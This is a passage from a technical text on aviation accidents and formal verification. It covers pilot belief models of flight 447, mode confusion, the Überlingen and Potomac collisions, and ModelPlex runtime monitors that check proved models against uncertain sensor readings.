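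| Step | What the pilot observes | Action | What the pilot disregards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceleration, shaking and a stall alarm | Pull | The alarm, and the rule that shaking means a stall |
| 2 | No alarm, a faster descent, and guidance to pull | Pull | The rule that pulling cures excessive speed |
| 3 | The same as in step 2 | Push | The guidance |
| 4 | The same, but with the alarm on again | Pull | The rule that the alarm means a stall |

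The researchers judge which scenarios are plausible by comparing them with known cognitive biases, systematic errors in human judgment. They define each bias as a logical pattern. Step 1 fits attention bias, because the pilot concentrates on one worrying observation and misses another. Step 2 fits escalation of commitment, in which people repeat an action that has just failed. Step 4 fits confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that agrees with one's beliefs.

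In another scenario, the pilot hears the alarm but doesn't connect it with a stall. In a third, he recognizes the stall but doesn't know the correct response. A pilot who misses the alarm might need a visual warning as well, while one who doesn't know what to do needs training. The pilot's actions alone don't show which remedy would have worked.

The biases rule out fewer explanations than one might hope. The researchers matched biases to scenarios by hand, and some bias patterns are hard to tell apart. They had not yet checked the results with aviation experts. Some scenarios are absurd, such as one in which a professional pilot forgets every rule for recognizing either danger. The model also leaves out engine thrust. Fouillard and colleagues say that all the pilots' actions were rational if the pilots believed the aircraft was too fast, but they also selected full thrust, which doesn't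 fit that belief.

### Mode confusion

An automatic system can respond differently to the same input depending on its mode. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 came in too low and too slowly at San Francisco and hit an embankment in front of the runway, killing three passengers. In Ahrenbach's analysis, the pilot believed the autothrottle, which can maintain the aircraft's speed, was on when it was off.

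Engineers can look for such confusion before an accident by modeling both the automation and the operator's idea of it. Suppose the small aircraft gets an autopilot with these rules:

- Dialing in a target altitude arms the level-off.
- Near the target, an armed autopilot switches by itself from climb mode to capture mode, in which it gradually levels off. The switch also disarms it.
- Turning the speed wheel puts the autopilot in climb mode at the chosen rate, whatever it was doing before.

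The pilot has a simpler idea, which is that after dialing in a target, the aircraft will level off there at any climb rate. A model checker tries every possible order of events and compares the two. It finds a difference after three events:

| Event | Actual mode | Will the aircraft level off? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb, not armed | No | No |
| The pilot dials in 5,000 feet | Climb, armed | Yes | Yes |
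| The aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Capture, not armed | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot turns the speed wheel | Climb, not armed | No | Yes |

In a NASA flight simulator in the 1990s, a crew's aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude of 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." John Rushby modeled the autopilot, which was from the MD-88 airliner, and a pilot's likely idea of how it worked. He reported in 2002 that the model checker Murphi had automatically found the sequence of events that led to the surprise.

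Engineers could change the small aircraft's autopilot so that the level-off stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target. They could also teach pilots that turning the wheel in capture mode cancels the level-off. But this training helps only if pilots can see when capture mode begins, because the autopilot enters it without any action from them. For this reason, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's method, also published in 2002, checks whether the display and the training together give pilots enough information to follow the mode changes that matter for the task.

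These methods need a description of what operators think, which may be wrong for a particular pilot. But engineers can get that description from training manuals or interviews before anything goes wrong, and then use the analysis to predict a problem. The models of flight 447, by contrast, explain a problem that has already happened.

Flight 447 may have involved mode confusion too. The flight director, which uses two bars on the display to show pilots how to steer, lost its bars when the speed readings became unreliable. When the bars came back, they guided the pilots to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute instead of to their cruising altitude. Neither copilot mentioned the change. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the bars believing they would keep him at the cruising altitude. It questions whether the bars should return automatically, since pilots have to switch the autopilot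 back on themselves.

### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, the predecessor of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. Just after that, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft were descending when they collided. Under the rules for TCAS, pilots should have followed its instruction over the controller's.

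In *Aviation Safety*, Rungta, Brat and colleagues (2013) built a NASA model of the whole situation, including the pilots, the controller, both aircraft, the radar and the distance between the controller's two workstations. Each person in the model has beliefs that can differ from the facts. The controller is alone while his colleague rests, maintenance has disabled the phones and part of the warning system, and a late flight to another airport distracts him.

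The time that each activity takes varies from run to run. In 10 simulated runs, the result depended on when the controller noticed the conflict:

| When the controller gave his instruction | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first TCAS alert | 3 | 0 |
| Between the alert and the TCAS instruction | 5 | 2 |
| After the TCAS instruction | 2 | 0 |

When the controller acted early, the Tupolev was already descending by the time TCAS chose its instructions, so TCAS told the DHL aircraft to climb. In both collisions, the Tupolev crew switched off the autopilot to descend just as TCAS gave its instruction. The runs in the last row assume that the Tupolev crew ignored TCAS and flew level until the controller spoke, though nobody knows what the real crew would have done. Under that assumption, the DHL aircraft passed more than 600 feet below the Tupolev.

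The researchers also used model checking to explore combinations of the shortest, median and longest durations. About a third of the runs ended in a collision. Real durations aren't equally likely to take each of those three values, so this fraction is not the probability of a collision that night. The model also leaves out chance errors in what people believe, such as a misheard instruction. Generating one run took about 15 minutes, and the team estimated that checking every possible duration would take weeks.

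Even so, the late flight was not the only cause, because in some runs the aircraft collided even though the controller had finished dealing with that flight before the first TCAS alert. This supports having a second controller on duty and telling controllers when maintenance has disabled their equipment. The modelers can also compare different training by changing what the pilots initially believe, for example that TCAS overrules the controller. TCAS advises pilots, who may be receiving different advice from someone else, but Rungta and colleagues argue that its certification treated it as a system that flies the aircraft.

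### The 2025 collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes two mistaken beliefs the helicopter crew held, about their altitude and the jet's position.

The helicopter was on a route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet, but the collision happened at about 278 feet. The NTSB concluded that the crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low. It would then have shown about 178 feet, so the crew believed they were below the limit. The investigators found no sign that the altimeter had failed. Several small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, could add up to more than 100 feet.

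The bounded-error method would have exposed this problem on paper. Army procedures required helicopters to stay at least 100 feet above the ground, which over the river is nearly the same as 100 feet above sea level. If an altimeter can be wrong by 100 feet in either direction, it must read 100 feet or less to guarantee that the helicopter is below the maximum and 200 feet or more to guarantee that it is above the minimum, so no reading guarantees both. On the part of the route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 recorded helicopter flights exceeded the maximum at some point.

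The Army later told pilots of this type of helicopter to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude when they carry external fuel tanks, which can increase altimeter error. This margin covers only half of a 100-foot error. The NTSB recommended that the Army's manuals state the total error that an airworthy altimeter can have.

Most of the Army pilots whom the investigators interviewed also mistakenly believed that staying below the maximum altitude kept them clear of airliners. An accurate altimeter wouldn't have corrected this belief. The route passed close to the approach path for runway 33, and no procedure kept the two kinds of traffic apart. The NTSB named the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) placement of the route as part of the probable cause. The FAA removed that section of the route in March 2025.

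The crew were also mistaken about the jet. The controller told them that it was circling to runway 33, but interference obscured that part of the message. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind it, but they missed the instruction because one of them pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. Only 5 to 7 percent of the jets landing toward the north used runway 33. The instructor pilot probably thought that the jet was one of several whose lights he could see ahead, on their way to runway 1.

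Just before the collision, the instructor told the other pilot to "kinda come left". This would have taken them away from traffic for runway 1, but the jet was on their left. The NTSB recommended training Army crews on the airport's runways and approach paths. It also simulated a version of ACAS X that gives the jet's pilots avoidance instructions at lower altitudes than the existing system. In the simulation, this reduced the risk of collision by more than 90 percent. The new version would help even if the helicopter crew were wrong about where the jet was, as long as the jet's pilots followed the instructions.

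### When operators have no consistent belief

The instructor's last instruction fits the assumption that pilots do what they believe is safe, but one of his earlier actions doesn't. When the controller first mentioned the jet, the instructor answered almost at once that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The NTSB thinks he gave this reply out of routine, without identifying the jet, and was later unsure which of the lights was the jet. In Ahrenbach's logic, the instructor's request would mean that he believed he knew where the jet was.

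The assumption can also fail when a pilot understands the situation perfectly. If another aircraft is about to hit the small aircraft at 900 feet, the small aircraft's pilot may descend and risk hitting the ground. The logic would imply that the pilot was mistaken about the altitude, unless the modeler had included this exception in the safety precondition.

Stress makes consistent beliefs less likely. The BEA describes how surprise, failed attempts to understand what was happening and poor coordination made each other worse, until the crew of flight 447 had lost "cognitive control of the situation". The other copilot told the captain that they had "tried everything". A logic that requires consistent beliefs has to assign some belief to a pilot in this state. Fouillard and colleagues can instead treat a pilot as having no idea what to do, as they do in one scenario, but then they can't explain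 why he chose one action over another.

A model fitted to one accident also shows little about the next. In earlier incidents with unreliable speed readings, other crews had ignored stall warnings or thought they were false, and the BEA expects crews to do so again. Those flights didn't end in a crash, so a disregarded warning on its own is a poor predictor of an accident. A better test would be to write down the rules and safety preconditions in advance and use them to predict what pilots will do in a simulator, including in sessions that end well. This would still be imperfect, because pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

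In a safety proof, the modeler can let the pilot act on any belief that the displays and training don't rule out, without knowing which one the pilot will have. More cautiously, the modeler can use dL's choice operator to let the pilot do anything the controls allow. With that choice, the proof for the small aircraft fails, because the pilot may descend at 900 feet. The designers could add a function that blocks low descents, but it would depend on an altimeter.

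Flight 447 shows why this dependence is a problem. The aircraft switched off its stall protection because its speed readings had become unreliable, and it handed control to the pilots at the same moment. A proof could establish how long an aircraft stays recoverable after such a handover if the pilots make limited but wrong inputs. Designers could then compare that time with how long surprised crews take to understand what has happened. Flight 447 left its safe operating range less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

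## Checking the proof's assumptions while the system runs

The proof for the small aircraft assumes that the altimeter is never off by more than 100 feet, but it can't guarantee that a given altimeter stays within this bound on a given flight. A runtime monitor can test some such assumptions during operation. It compares measurements with the proved model and switches to a fallback control, such as climbing, when the measurements don't fit the model.

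### Why watching for the accident is too late

A monitor that checks whether the aircraft is above ground raises its alarm only after the aircraft has hit the ground. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that checking the invariant instead doesn't help. The proof covers the controller only in states that satisfy the invariant, so once the invariant is false, the proof no longer covers any action. For the small aircraft, the invariant and the safety condition are the same, alt > 0.

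The invariant also leaves out most of what the proof assumes. If the aircraft descends from 5,000 feet at 2,000 feet per second, twice the modeled rate, it is still at 3,000 feet a second later, so a monitor that checks only the invariant raises no alarm. But the aircraft no longer moves as the proof assumed, and if it later descended at that rate from 1,500 feet, it would hit the ground in less than a second.

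### Turning a proved model into a test

ModelPlex is a method for deriving a better test from the model itself. It takes two successive states of the real system and asks whether at least one run of the model leads from one to the other in a single cycle. With a plus sign marking the later values, the question for the small aircraft is

⟨ctrl; plant⟩(alt = alt⁺ ∧ yv = yv⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

A flight computer can't easily evaluate this formula because it contains a choice and a differential equation. ModelPlex therefore uses the proof rules of dL before the flight to replace each part of the program with arithmetic. The choice becomes "or" (∨), the test becomes a condition on the earlier altitude, and the differential equation becomes its solution:

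((alt > 1 ∧ yv⁺ = −1) ∨ yv⁺ = 1) ∧ alt⁺ = alt + yv⁺·t⁺ ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ 1

If an aircraft descends for one second from 5,000 feet, the formula allows only an altitude of 4,000 feet. The monitor raises an alarm if the aircraft is at 3,000 feet.

Such formulas are easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, the model sets the clock to zero with t := 0, but the monitor must not require t⁺ = 0, because the clock has been running since that reset. ModelPlex avoids these mistakes by producing a proof along with the formula. If the formula has been true for every cycle so far, the safety proof applies to the run up to that point.

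Some motions have no simple solution to put into the formula. For these, the monitor can check that the new state is still inside a region that the safety proof used. This check also allows harmless departures from the modeled path.

Mitsch and Platzer describe three monitors for different moments in a cycle:

- The model monitor uses the whole formula above and checks the motion that has just taken place.
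- The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the motors or control surfaces. For the aircraft, it accepts any climb, and a descent only from above 1,000 feet. The software that chooses the command can be unproved, for example a neural network.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the command would still be safe if the coming motion departed from the model by up to a given amount. If the aircraft might sink 10 percent faster than commanded, it accepts a descent only from above 1,100 feet.

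A simulated water tank shows why a system needs more than the controller monitor. *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021), a patent on the method, describes a pump controller that runs every two seconds and must not let the tank overflow. At four seconds, the controller commanded too high a flow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the tank filled slightly faster than the model predicted. The controller's commands were fine, so only the model monitor detected the difference, at 14 seconds.

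### What a fallback can recover

Older designs known as Simplex also switch from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to Platzer, ModelPlex monitors differ in that they come with proofs of correctness and check the physical motion as well as the commands.

Here, a program counts as a fallback if the controller monitor would accept every outcome it can produce. For the small aircraft, the fallback can be "climb". *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves two theorems about recovering with a fallback.

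One theorem shows that if the invariant is true and the fallback replaces a rejected command before it takes effect, the invariant is still true after the next stretch of motion, as long as that motion follows the model. The result is strong because software can discard a command it hasn't yet sent.

The other theorem covers motion that doesn't fit the model, and it guarantees much less. Suppose the aircraft starts a descent at 1,050 feet, and a downdraft makes it sink 1,100 feet in one second instead of 1,000. The model monitor detects the mismatch only at the end of that second, when the aircraft is already 50 feet below ground level. The theorem establishes only that the model aircraft would have been safe if it had climbed from 1,050 feet instead, and the alarm comes a second too late for the real aircraft to do that.

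The designers need a bound on the downdraft to prevent this crash. A prediction monitor that allowed for 10 percent extra sink would have rejected the descent at 1,050 feet. Without a bound, Mitsch and Platzer's method can only start the fallback as early as possible and can't guarantee safety.

The fallback also has to take over early enough to keep the system safe. The patent's method first proves the fallback safe on its own, which yields an invariant that the prediction monitor then uses as its safety condition. An experimental controller can act freely until its next action might lead to a state from which the fallback could no longer keep the system safe.

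### Monitoring through an imperfect sensor

The monitor formula for the aircraft requires the new altitude to equal the predicted one exactly, so with a real altimeter it would raise an alarm in nearly every cycle. If the altimeter shows 5,040 feet and then, after a one-second descent, 3,960 feet, the readings differ by 80 feet more than the model predicts, though each may be only 40 feet off.

Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper solves this by asking whether *some* pair of true values within the error bound Δ could explain the two readings. The first reading can be too high by Δ and the second too low by Δ, or the other way round. For readings r and r⁺, the condition on the altitude therefore becomes

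|r⁺ − (r + yv⁺·t⁺)| ≤ 2Δ

With Δ = 100 feet, the monitor accepts a mismatch of up to 200 feet, so it can miss a real problem. For example, the controller from the bounded-error proof descends at readings above 1,100 feet, so it descends if the aircraft is at 1,010 feet and the altimeter shows 1,110. If a downdraft then makes the aircraft fall 1,060 feet in a second, it ends up 50 feet underground. The altimeter can show 50 feet above ground and still be within its error bound. The monitor would raise no alarm, because that reading is only 60 feet lower than the model predicts.

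The monitor can't measure the true value exactly, so the controller has to allow for the error. Mitsch and Platzer require that *every* possible true value within Δ of the reading satisfies the invariant, both now and after the next cycle and reading. They call this a contraction. For the aircraft, it means that the reading must always stay above 100 feet.

A one-second descent from a reading of r feet can end at a reading as low as r − 1,200 feet without triggering an alarm. To keep the final reading above 100 feet, the controller may descend only at readings above 1,300 feet. This threshold is 200 feet higher than in the bounded-error proof, to cover any unmodeled motion that the monitor can't distinguish from sensor error. With it, if the monitor raises no alarm and the altimeter's error stays within its bound, the aircraft is above ground.

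### Slow drift in an intruder's speed

The 2018 paper's running example has two aircraft. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and the other aircraft can fly straight or circle to avoid it. This second aircraft measures the intruder's speed, which is really 0.5, with an error of up to Δ = 0.1. Since the modeled speed never changes, two successive readings can differ by at most 0.2.

From step 0 to step 5, the readings vary around 0.5 as they should. At steps 6 and 7, they drift away, but each change is too small to trigger the monitor. It raises an alarm only at step 8, when a single change exceeds 0.2.

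The true speed can drift by up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps without causing an alarm. Each check allows successive readings to depart from the model by up to 2Δ, so the readings can move by 2Δn, and the true speed can differ from the reading by Δ at the start and by another Δ at the end. After eight steps the drift can reach 1.8, so an intruder could speed up from 0.5 to 2.3 unnoticed. A maneuver that relies on the intruder's speed for eight steps would have to be safe for this whole range, which would rule out most maneuvers.

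The remedy is to remember earlier readings, much as the pilot with a memory did in the d4L model. Mitsch and Platzer's rolling estimator keeps only the lowest and highest values that fit the whole history. After each new reading ŷ, it updates them as follows:

- lowest = max(ŷ − Δ, previous lowest + modeled change)
- highest = min(ŷ + Δ, previous highest + modeled change)

For the intruder, the modeled change is zero. The readings in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern of the published example:

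| Step | Reading | Difference from last reading | Check of successive readings | Speeds that fit the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | – | – | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | Passes | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.16 | Passes | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.55 | Under 0.2 | Passes | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.15 | Passes | None: alarm |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Passes | – |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.25 | Alarm | – |

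At step 6, the true speed would have to be at least 0.60 to fit the new reading and at most 0.52 to fit the old ones. No speed fits both, so the rolling estimator detects the drift two steps sooner. Ordinary noise also helps it, because readings with errors in opposite directions narrow the range of possible speeds. In the extreme case, readings of 0.4 and 0.6 leave only 0.5.

This precision depends on knowing exactly how the quantity should change. If wind could alter the intruder's speed by 0.02 per step, the range would have to grow by 0.02 in each direction before every reading, and any drift slower than that could be mistaken for the effect of wind.

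### Size and accuracy of the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors that account for sensor uncertainty for five models. They simulated three of the models with random sensor errors and measured how often the monitors were right, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of steps without an alarm that needed none. Recall is the share of steps needing no alarm on which the monitor raised none.

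| Model | Operators in the formula | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Train control | 206 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Flight | 169 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Road traffic | 877 | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| Robot | 10,980 | Not simulated | Not simulated |

Generating the monitor took 4 seconds for the water tank, 11 for the train, 108 for road traffic and about 32 minutes for the robot. The robot's formula is so long partly because the software stopped simplifying it after two minutes. The monitor is generated before the system starts, so while the system runs, the computer only has to insert numbers into the formula. Even 10,980 operations take a modern processor well under a millisecond.

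The monitors' accuracy is harder to judge. With perfect sensors, they classified every simulated step correctly. With sensor errors, even the train's recall of 0.98 means a false alarm on 2 percent of the steps that needed none, which would be about 72 false alarms an hour at one check per second. The flight figures come from five runs of 15 steps each, while the others are averages over 100 runs of 50 steps.

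### From the formula to machine code

The monitor formulas use real numbers, but computers usually store rounded ones. Near a threshold, rounding can turn a failed check into a passed one. VeriPhy, which Rose Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018, prevents this error with interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a lower and an upper limit that it is sure to lie between.

VeriPhy combines several proof tools to extend the safety guarantee to the machine code. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the safety proof of the model comes from KeYmaera X, and the proofs about interval arithmetic from another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. VeriPhy then generates a program in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. The team also built a verified checker for the KeYmaera X proofs, so users have to trust less software.

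Bohrer and colleagues ran the resulting code in the simulator AirSim and on a ground robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A later paper, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots*, applies the approach to robots that drive through a series of given points. These tests are good evidence that the method can run on modest hardware, but they can't show that another robot's sensors stay within their error bounds.

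Ishii's simulated drives with the self-driving software Autoware indicate how often a realistic vehicle departs from a proved model. A live monitor with the same conditions and tolerances would have switched to a fallback on about one in five stretches of driving.

### Sensor faults that fit the model

All the theorems about sensor uncertainty assume that no sensor's error ever exceeds its stated limit. The monitor can't fully check this, because it gets its information from the same sensors. It can detect a fault if the false readings change in a way the model doesn't predict, but otherwise it may miss the fault.

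This check cannot detect a constant bias. Suppose the altimeter always reads 350 feet too high. The aircraft is at 980 feet, the altimeter shows 1,330, and the controller descends. A second later, the aircraft is 20 feet underground and the altimeter shows 330, exactly as predicted. The rolling estimator doesn't help either, because a constant error shifts every reading by the same amount. The false angle-of-attack reading on Lion Air 610 was this type of offset.

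Whether a frozen sensor causes an alarm depends on what it measures. An altimeter stuck at 1,500 feet causes an alarm after one descent, because the model predicts 500 feet. But a stuck reading of the intruder's speed matches the prediction, since the model assumes that speed stays constant, so the intruder could double its speed without causing an alarm.

Slow drift is difficult to detect because the error changes so little in each cycle. An altimeter error that grows by 10 feet an hour adds about 0.003 feet per one-second cycle. The rolling estimator could detect this in principle, but only if the model predicted the aircraft's vertical motion more precisely than that, and ordinary air currents move the aircraft by much more in each cycle.

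An attacker who knows the model can create false readings that fit it. A monitor also can't check anything about objects the software isn't tracking, such as the woman under the Cruise robotaxi.

Even when the monitor raises an alarm, it often can't distinguish a sensor error from unexpected vehicle motion. A fallback that relies on the suspect sensor is therefore a poor choice. The small aircraft avoids this problem because it can climb without an altimeter.

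### Adding more sensors

Mitsch and Platzer suggest that sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to find faults and correct outliers, can make the assumption of bounded errors true. How well this works depends on how many sensors there are and what makes them fail.

With two altimeters, the aircraft can detect some faults. If both readings are within 100 feet of the truth, they differ by at most 200 feet, so a larger difference proves that at least one altimeter has failed, though not which one. A smaller difference doesn't prove that both are working, because both could read 350 feet too high.

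An aircraft with three altimeters can carry on after one fails by using the middle reading. If at most one has failed, the middle reading is either from a working altimeter or between the readings of two working ones, so it is within 100 feet of the true altitude. The proof for a single altimeter then applies unchanged. But this relies on no two altimeters failing at once, an assumption that breaks when ice blocks several probes, as probably happened on Air France 447. Sensors that work on different principles, such as air pressure and radio waves, are less likely to fail together.

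Fusion can also hide a fault from the monitor. A Kalman filter relies partly on a model of the motion, so its estimates tend to follow the model even when the readings don't. A monitor that checks these estimates against the same model is partly comparing the model with itself. Engineers can avoid this by giving the monitor the raw readings.

### False alarms

A larger Δ reduces false alarms but makes the controller more cautious and the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the altimeter's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 feet. With Δ = 100 feet and one reading per second, comparing successive readings would raise about 17 false alarms an hour. With Δ = 150 feet, it would raise about one every 13 hours, but the reading needed for a descent would rise from 1,300 to 1,450 feet, and the monitor would accept mismatches of up to 300 feet.

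The rolling estimator is much more sensitive to a bound that is too small. It raises an alarm as soon as the difference between any two readings in the whole history is more than 2Δ away from the difference the model predicts. For the altimeter with Δ = 100 feet, this typically takes about half a minute. So although the rolling estimator is better at detecting drift, it needs a bound that the sensor's error almost never exceeds.

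The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. An unnecessary climb delays the small aircraft, but a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. If a monitor raises alarms often, Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model, since it probably doesn't describe the real system well enough.

### Whether a safe fallback exists in flight

A ground robot can usually stop and wait for help, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Its fallback must therefore be a maneuver, and no maneuver is safe in every situation.

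The flight model in the 2018 paper shows the difficulty. It permits flying straight only if one condition is true and circling only if another is. Suppose both aircraft fly at speed 1 on parallel headings, with the intruder 5 units to the left. The condition for flying straight is then 0 > 2, and the one for circling is −5 + 1 > 2. Both are false, so the model permits no action, even though flying straight would be safe because the distance between the aircraft would never change.

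The definition of a fallback allows this situation because it requires only that the controller monitor accept every outcome of the fallback, and a program with no outcomes meets that requirement. The designers should therefore prove separately that the fallback has at least one permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. This is obvious for the small aircraft, since climbing is always permitted. For the flight model, the proof would fail and reveal the gap.

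A vehicle may not be able to continue indefinitely with a maneuver that avoids a collision for now. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so the fallback must include a plan for landing, possibly without the sensor that caused the alarm. The usual plan today is to hand control to the pilots, but that doesn't count as a fallback under the theorems, because nobody has proved what a surprised crew will do.

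### Which assumptions a monitor can test

In their 2025 survey of published guarantees, Li and colleagues included only assumptions that could turn out to be false. They left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict. This is a useful minimum standard, but an assumption can be false without any sign of it in the measurements that a vehicle takes. For the small aircraft, the main assumptions compare as follows:

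| Assumption | Possible check in flight | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft climbs and descends at the commanded rate | Compare each reading with the predicted one | Deviations that look like sensor error |
| The controller decides at least once a second | Measure the time between decisions | A frozen computer, unless the clock and alarm are separate from it |
| The altimeter is within 100 feet of the truth | Compare it with other altimeters | Altimeters that fail together |
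| The ground is at altitude zero | Measure the height above ground by radio | Rising ground ahead of the aircraft |

Assumptions about learned perception are harder to test because many of them concern large numbers of images or runs. One is that no distribution shift has occurred since the team collected its calibration data. Engineers can't check this with two successive measurements and have to compare many new images with the old ones, as Peper and colleagues did for new environments. By the time they have enough images, the vehicle has already been driving in the changed conditions.

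Some monitors use conformal prediction themselves, for example to warn that a vehicle may soon become unsafe. Li and colleagues note that the monitors' stated confidence no longer holds once the distribution has shifted. Such a monitor may therefore become unreliable in exactly the conditions the engineers added it for, so they need a separate test for the shift.
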